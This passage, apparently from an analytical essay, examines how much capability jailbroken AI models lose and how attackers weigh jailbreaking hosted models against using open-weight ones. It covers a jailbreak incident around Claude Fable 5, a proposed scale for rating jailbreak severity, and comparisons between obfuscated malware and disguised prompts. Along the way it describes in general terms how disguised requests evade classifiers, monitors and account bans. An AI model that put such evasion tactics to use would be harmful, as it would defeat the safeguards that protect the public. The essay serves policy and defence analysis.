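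An attacker can run an open model on their own hardware, with no separate classifier and no account for a developer to close. A reseller instead provides access to a hosted model through someone else's account. The developer's filters presumably still screen those requests, but a ban falls on the reseller's account rather than the attacker's.

Open models usually have some refusal training, so their users may still need a jailbreak. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that attackers were using older open models whose safeguards are "easy to overcome". When a model refused, attackers could start a new session and try again, which worked well enough for many of them. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

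Some attackers pay others to do this work. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets now sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services. The table compares the attackers' options.

| Option | What happens to the filter | Main drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak a leading hosted model | The attacker has to beat it | Possible loss of capability, and the risk of a ban |
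| Buy resold access to a hosted model | It probably still applies | The reseller may lose the account |
| Use an open model | The attacker beats weak refusals or removes them | The model is less capable than the leading ones |
| Buy a jailbroken model | The seller has already beaten it | The price, and uncertain quality |

None of these accounts measures a jailbreak tax. The popularity of cheap open models could mean that leading models are hard to jailbreak, or only that most attackers don't need them. The NCSC's findings favour the second explanation. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also easy to detect. An attacker looking for an undiscovered flaw would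 have a stronger reason to jailbreak a leading model.

Misuse reports also leave out whatever developers fail to notice. They are especially unlikely to include a jailbreak that evades the filter, preserves the model's capability and is used only by a careful user.

### When a jailbroken model is worth using

A jailbroken frontier model is worth using only if it still beats the best unguarded model the attacker can get. The largest tax an attacker can accept is therefore:

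break-even tax = 1 − (unguarded model's accuracy / frontier model's normal accuracy)

Suppose a frontier model completes 80% of some set of tasks and the best open-weight model completes 72%. The break-even jailbreak tax is then a 10% relative loss in performance, which would bring the frontier model down to 72%. An attacker whose jailbreak reduces performance by more than that would do better with the open-weight model.

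If the frontier model has a new ability and completes 60% of tasks while the open model completes only 15%, the break-even tax is 75%. A jailbreak with a 40% tax would still leave the attacker with a 36% success rate, more than twice the open model's. The tax therefore gives the least protection where the frontier model is furthest ahead, which is also where misuse would add most to what attackers can already do.

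Estimates of that lead vary with the type of task. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that on an index of general capability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. The strongest open model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

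The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to the lag an attacker would experience on an unfamiliar task.

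The lead over an individual open model can be much smaller. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). An attacker who triggers Fable 5's classifiers gets Opus 4.8 instead, so they may end up with a model no better than one they could download.

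Zhu and colleagues provide a rough test of whether a jailbroken frontier model outperforms the open models available at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, under an average jailbreak, beat an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five science tests. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 about four months earlier, which is roughly the average lag between frontier and open models, so it can stand in for an open model. On this evidence, someone with biology questions in early 2026 would have got better answers from the jailbroken model than from an open one.

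The comparison favors the jailbroken model, because Opus 4.6 was thinking at maximum effort and Sonnet 4.5 was not. Sonnet models are also smaller and cheaper than Opus models, so the best open model may do better than Sonnet 4.5. The result may reverse on agent tasks, where the jailbroken Opus 4.6 averaged only about 35%. Any open model that scored higher on those tasks would have been a better choice for an attacker, unless the attacker knew to use the one cipher that barely reduced the model's performance.

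An attacker may also accept a somewhat weaker open model to avoid spending weeks on a jailbreak that the developer could block the next day. But some ways of removing an open model's safeguards damage its abilities, as Kabir and Tiganj found, so the fair comparison is between the jailbroken model and the open model after that damage.

Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that companies' guardrails won't work in the long term because smaller, cheaper open models are becoming available. The measured lags partly support this. If open models keep trailing leading models by the same amount of time, even a perfect filter on a leading model would keep its abilities from attackers for only some months, though defenders could use that time to find and fix weaknesses.

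### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the question of what attackers could already do without a jailbreak became political. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension.

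The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On this account, the jailbreak worked but gave nothing new to an attacker with access to the other models, and that would be true even if it caused no loss of capability.

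Anthropic's comparison has two weak points. The announcement doesn't explain how the company prompted the weaker models, and a model finds a flaw more easily if someone directs it to the right code. The test also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it could not rule out that the same technique would have drawn more advanced help from Fable 5 on harder targets. Anthropic states, however, that the technique exposed no ability unique to its most capable models.

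Some outside experts shared Anthropic's view. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, head of the company Luta Security, had seen a copy of the findings and considered the prompts defensive. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thought the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Stamos was also campaigning against the restrictions and had organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed.

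The government described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic had referred to "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the American think tank CNAS published four days before the controls ended, treated the jailbreak's severity as still in dispute.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier may unlock only requests within this margin, which Anthropic never considered very dangerous. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in this minor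 category.

The margin makes the bypass rate a less reliable measure of risk. If 90 of 100 blocked requests belong to the margin and a jailbreak unlocks only those, its bypass rate is 90%, but it gives no access to the most harmful help. A jailbreak that unlocked only the other ten would look far weaker, with a bypass rate of 10%.

Anthropic also wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But CNAS, citing the model's own documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days. Experts could evidently get some forbidden help, even if no single method unlocked everything.

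### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's findings were. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below. It combines four measures:

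- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and types of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

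The jailbreak tax affects the first measure, since a jailbreak that makes answers worse helps the attacker less. The last two measure effort. Anthropic treats hacking skill separately from skill in prompting models, so a jailbreak that only an expert prompter can reproduce may still score highly for capability gain.

An assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor can raise the provisional level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include that the jailbreak has no quick fix, or that it has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4, and help with a harmless exercise from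 common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Because the scale measures gain over existing tools, a jailbreak's rating can fall while the model's output stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same result would be rated zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Ratings should also fall as open-weight models catch up.

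This makes sense for a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since blocking help that is available elsewhere achieves little. It's less useful for judging how much danger the public faces. If an open model became able to do everything a jailbroken frontier model can, the jailbreak's rating would drop to zero, even though attackers would be better equipped than before.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning in the rules for Fable 5's filters. The rules are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, while allowing much of the searching that those models can already do. What the rules forbid therefore changes as competitors' models improve.

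Because the scores are added, a jailbreak with a small capability gain can outrank one with a large gain if it is broader, easier to use and already public. This may be right for a weakness that thousands of people could exploit, but the total could understate the damage a well-funded group could do with a secret, difficult jailbreak that preserves the model's full ability. The scoring system corrects for this only by letting the assessor raise a rating.

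Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposed CJS scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry has used for nearly two decades. Critics complain that CVSS ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. The American cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

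Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are being rated would own the scale. The writer has a stake in this as a founding member of a project developing a rival scoring system, but the Fable 5 episode supports the objection. A zero for capability gain overrides the other three measures, and in June the evidence that the gain was close to zero came mainly from Anthropic's own tests. An outsider would need the jailbreak, the guarded model and several competing models to check such a score.

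CNAS would give that job to the government, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. It proposes four measures of its own: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting help is, how many people can obtain the technique, and what CNAS calls depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for a single reply or lasts through a long conversation or an agent's whole task. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth, although a jailbreak that barely affects single answers can do much more damage to an agent's work.

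The CJS scale also covers only hacking. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* identifies a similar gap in the programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks to Anthropic. It praises the programme for letting anyone take part without a confidentiality agreement, but points out that it is unpaid and has no equivalent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Researchers have measured the jailbreak tax most thoroughly in biology, which the CJS scale doesn't rate.

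### Whether safety cases count on lost capability

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues advised developers not to count on jailbreaks reducing a model's capability when they write safety cases. They added that a risk assessment should discount the help available from a jailbroken model only if someone has tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. It is unclear whether any developer's safety case had depended on such a discount, or whether any developer changed its safety case in response.

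When Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, it counted a jailbreak as a failure if it evaded the filter but ruined the answers. Developers who cite the low number of successes as evidence that the filter blocks attacks would therefore be relying partly on lost capability.

OpenAI has relied more openly on the idea that jailbreaks reduce capability, in its argument about long cyberattacks that need a new jailbreak at each turn. But it did not assume the same for universal jailbreaks. It tested one on GPT-5.6 Sol and found almost no loss. Zhu and colleagues recommend this kind of test, although nothing indicates that their paper prompted OpenAI's.

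Anthropic's June account of Fable 5's defences lists refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of misuse patterns, but doesn't mention worse answers from a jailbroken model as a layer of protection. Anthropic expects successful jailbreaks to take a lot of effort. Under the CJS scale, published a few days later, lost capability counts only in the rating of a specific jailbreak. A developer who found that a jailbreak caused a 40% loss on one agent task could therefore lower that jailbreak's rating, but would have to test the next one separately.

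## Where the comparison with malware holds and where it fails

Researchers have borrowed ideas from malware to study jailbreaks since at least 2023. The survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes a group that applied obfuscation and other techniques from computer security to chatbots. The group hypothesized that a model trained to follow instructions behaves much like an ordinary computer program. If so, a disguised request should work about as well as a disguised program.

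In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) make a broader comparison with computer security, likening the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks that defenders have never seen before. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences. Most of their examples are software flaws, not disguised malware, so their argument is more relevant to the effort an attack takes than to the capability it loses.

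The table shows how jailbreaking a hosted model differs from disguising malware, and what each difference means for the attacker.

| Difference from malware | Minimum tax | Effort | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads disguised text with errors | Higher, but falling as models improve | Higher | Little effect |
| The attacker has to test on the defender's service | Unchanged, but harder to achieve | Higher | Higher |
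| The defender sees the whole exchange and the account | Higher if monitors work well | Higher | Higher |
| The answer only has to inform a reader | Lower for expert readers | Lower | Lower |
| One update protects every user | Higher until attackers find a replacement | Higher | Little effect |

### Exact and approximate execution

A packed program restores its original code exactly before running it, so a malware author can add a second or third layer of packing and lose only a little time. Adding layers of encoding to a jailbreak request works less well. Timm and colleagues combined many jailbreak techniques, but they re-encoded each request at most once because repeated re-encoding tends to produce prompts that models can't parse. If a model decoded each layer correctly 90% of the time, it would decode all three layers of a request correctly only 73% of the time.

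The failures also differ in how they can be fixed. When a bug in an obfuscation tool breaks an Android app, a programmer can fix the bug permanently. Nobody can debug a model this way when it misinterprets a disguised request, so an attacker has to find a disguise that the model interprets more accurately or wait for a better model.

Much of this difference disappears in more capable models. Zhu and colleagues found that on almost all of their 28 jailbreaks, the more capable Claude models lost no larger a share of their accuracy than the weaker ones did. The difference is most likely to persist when a model has to disguise all its work, as an agent would if a monitor read every step.

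Filters can also get better at decoding disguises, and a disguise helps the attacker only if the model can decode it and the filter can't. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites this gap between model and filter as a reason monitoring a model's outputs can fail.

The comparison with a processor already holds fairly well for jailbreaks that leave the question in plain language and mislead only the classifier, because the model has nothing to decode.

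One difference between malware and jailbreaks may grow as models become more capable. A processor runs malicious code the same way it runs any other code, but some models respond to harmful requests with deliberately flawed answers. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models produced more convincing flawed answers. If this behavior became common, attackers would lose more capability on harmful requests.

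### Private testing and testing on the defender's service

Malware authors can test whether a program evades detection before they release it, and can run it on a spare computer to see whether it still works. Until May 2025, many tested for detection with AVCheck, which checked programs against multiple antivirus products without raising alarms, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. The Record reports that Dutch police called this kind of service an "essential step in deploying malware". SecurityWeek reports that criminals often combined such services with others that disguised the malware.

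Private testing has its own risks. TechNadu's *Operation Endgame* reports that when police shut AVCheck down, they seized a database of its users' names, email addresses and payment details.

Someone jailbreaking a hosted model faces a much larger risk, because they have no copy of the developer's filter and must send forbidden requests to the company trying to catch them. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how a provider can flag users whose requests the filter repeatedly blocks, then warn them, reduce their access or ban them. If each blocked request had a 1% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker would have about an even chance of losing the account within 70 blocked requests. An attacker whose automated search triggered 10,000 blocks would lose about 100 accounts.

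Attackers can search for jailbreaks in private. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reports that some found on small open-weight models also worked on leading systems. An attacker can also estimate how much a jailbreak reduces a model's capability by applying it to harmless questions with known answers. But this test doesn't show whether the jailbreak gets forbidden requests past the filter, or whether the model would deliberately give false answers to them.

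An attacker who can't compare answers may not benefit from the lowest tax available. Suppose ten jailbreaks get past a filter, one with a tax of 5% and nine with a tax of 50%. An attacker who can tell which answers are best will use the first and lose 5%, while one who chooses at random will lose 45.5% on average. The minimum tax is therefore a good guide to what an expert can achieve, but a novice may end up closer to the average.

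### What the defender can see

An antivirus product typically examines a file or a program's behavior on one computer, and some malware behaves harmlessly until the observation ends. A jailbreaker can't use this trick, because the filter monitors the same exchange that delivers the answer. The developer also controls the computers that run the model, so it can inspect the question, the model's reasoning and activations, the answer, and the account's earlier requests.

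When a model decodes a disguised question, the developer can examine the result, much as antivirus companies ran encrypted viruses in emulators and examined the code after the viruses had decrypted themselves.

Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring both the model's reasoning and its activations. The visible answer has to follow the user's style instructions, which may include writing in code, but reasoning hidden from the user doesn't, so a developer may be able to keep it readable. Timm and colleagues also expect activation monitors to be harder to bypass than text filters in many cases, because they use the model's internal representation of what its response means.

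The parallel with emulators is imperfect because a scanner can match the bytes of a decrypted virus exactly, whereas a probe can miss unfamiliar patterns of activation. An attacker can search for patterns that the probe misses, which takes effort, or use a disguise that the model barely understands, which makes the model lose more capability.

Account history is useful only if the developer can link an attacker's requests to each other, and an attacker can make this harder by splitting them among several accounts or buying access from a reseller. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, although GovAI notes that developers can study broad patterns of misuse without having staff read individual users' data.

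The developer loses all these advantages when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

### Acting on a machine and informing a reader

Malware has to act on a victim's computer, for example by encrypting files, and every protected computer gives defenders another chance to stop it. If a program evades detection on only 10% of computers, it fails on the other 90%. But if a jailbreak works on 10% of tries, the attacker needs about ten tries on average to get an answer, which they can then keep and share with people who never have to face the filter. The low success rate mainly adds to the attacker's effort and risk of being detected.

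One wrong byte can crash a program, but a person can usually understand an answer with misspelt words or a missing sentence. An expert may also be able to correct more serious mistakes, so a measured loss of accuracy can overstate how much capability an expert loses, though not how much a novice loses.

The comparison with malware is closer for agents that carry out cyberattacks. An agent must act on real computers one step at a time, and both the model's developer and the victim can watch for suspicious activity. A block at any step may end the attack. In OpenAI's tests, blocks ended most of the hacking attempts by a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol.

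### How quickly each side adapts

Disguises for malware often don't last long. In 2010, the distributors of the most frequently downloaded malware families typically repacked their programs every few days. Williams-King and colleagues describe a jailbreak that lasted far longer. From September 2022 to July 2024, users could override the standing instructions of OpenAI's leading models with a single well-known phrase.

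Those 22 months are a poor guide to how long an evasion would last today. The phrase defeated instructions developers had written into the prompt, which are much weaker than a trained classifier. More recently, Anthropic had a new classifier ready to block the technique in the Amazon report within 18 days of the US government's order. Quanta Magazine explains that companies can patch such weaknesses quickly because they don't have to retrain the whole model. Updating a hosted service also protects every user at once, whereas nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

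A quick patch may not stop similar attacks. Anthropic considers software flaws generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues expect developers to block the exact prompts that circulate in public, but they found that attackers can reuse the mechanisms behind those prompts in new ones. Antivirus companies face the same problem when a signature catches one packed file but not the next one from the same packer.

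Improvements from one version of a model to the next can be uneven. Using attacks chosen by an expert, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four areas they tested, they found a similar or larger number in Grok 4.5.

Williams-King and colleagues argue that defenders fall behind when new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences. Their main precedent is the C programming language, where small mistakes can let an attacker take over a computer's memory. Decades of work on securing C programs had little success, and the most practical solution was to switch to languages that prevent such mistakes. Developers have no comparable replacement for today's language models, which receive instructions and data as the same kind of text.

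Williams-King and colleagues also argue that defenders can change the balance by investing heavily in advance, and there is now some evidence that this works. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could find a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 for about $58 and one in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for $278. FAR.AI found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000. It attributes the difference to more than a year of work on layered defences.

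FAR.AI's $14,000 figure excludes methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the target, including the automated attack that performed best in Zhu and colleagues' study. Franco (2026) found that some bypasses still worked in tests of three Anthropic models, two of them versions of Fable.

### The case that low-cost evasion will last

This forecast assumes that models will keep getting better at decoding disguised requests and that filters will keep using much less computing power than the models they protect. There would then always be some requests that the model could decode and the filter couldn't. Ball and colleagues proved that a gap in computing power can make some attacks impossible for a fast external filter to detect. Their stronger result covers far more powerful filters but requires a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Nobody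 has shown that a deployed model does this, so the gap in computing power is the more realistic concern.

The forecast also assumes that attackers will keep finding new methods as developers block old ones, and the record so far supports this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported almost no successful attacks. Davies has seen attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defences improved, and expects this to continue.

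However, more sophisticated attacks take more work to develop. The evidence that attackers will keep finding jailbreaks with little loss of capability is therefore stronger than the evidence that finding them will stay easy. Most attackers might still need little effort if experts published or sold their methods.

Attackers can also avoid the best filters by using a different model. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so security depends heavily on the least protected capable model available. On this view, evasion stays easy as long as one developer neglects the safeguards on a model that is good enough for the attacker's purpose.

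### The case that defenders can make evasion costly again

Defenders could make jailbreaking take more effort and carry a greater risk of exposure, even if jailbroken models lost almost no capability. Mrinank Sharma, who leads safeguards research at Anthropic, argues that if a jailbreak takes enough effort, "that deters a lot of people", according to Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*.

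Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* considers how a company could prevent disasters even if people could still jailbreak its models. A hosted service can use several different monitors and stop people from testing attacks on it repeatedly. An attacker would then have to evade all the monitors with little chance to practise. This assumes that the monitors have different weaknesses and that banned users can't easily open new accounts.

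Developers could also make evasion harder by restricting dangerous help to people they have vetted. Wybitul proposes sorting a model's outputs into categories and giving users access only to the categories their credentials allow. Developers could then apply much stricter filters to anonymous users without shutting out professionals. Anthropic expects to block high-risk security work, such as developing exploits, on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users.

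Under such a system, an attacker would need a stolen credential or help from someone with legitimate access. The system would work only if developers could reliably verify identities, and Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality when the export controls took effect.

Raising the minimum tax is harder, because probes and reasoning monitors would have to recognise almost any harmful request that the model can interpret, even one designed to evade them. The only jailbreaks left would then be those that the model has difficulty interpreting, and these have a high tax. There seems to be no published test of whether probes in a deployed system can do this against the best automated attack.

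The defenders' case also depends on what other developers do. FAR.AI argues that defences already in use at other companies could fix every weakness it found. If the remaining developers adopted them, attackers would no longer have an easy hosted alternative. Attackers could still remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so defenders also need open models to stay well behind the leading ones in the most dangerous abilities.
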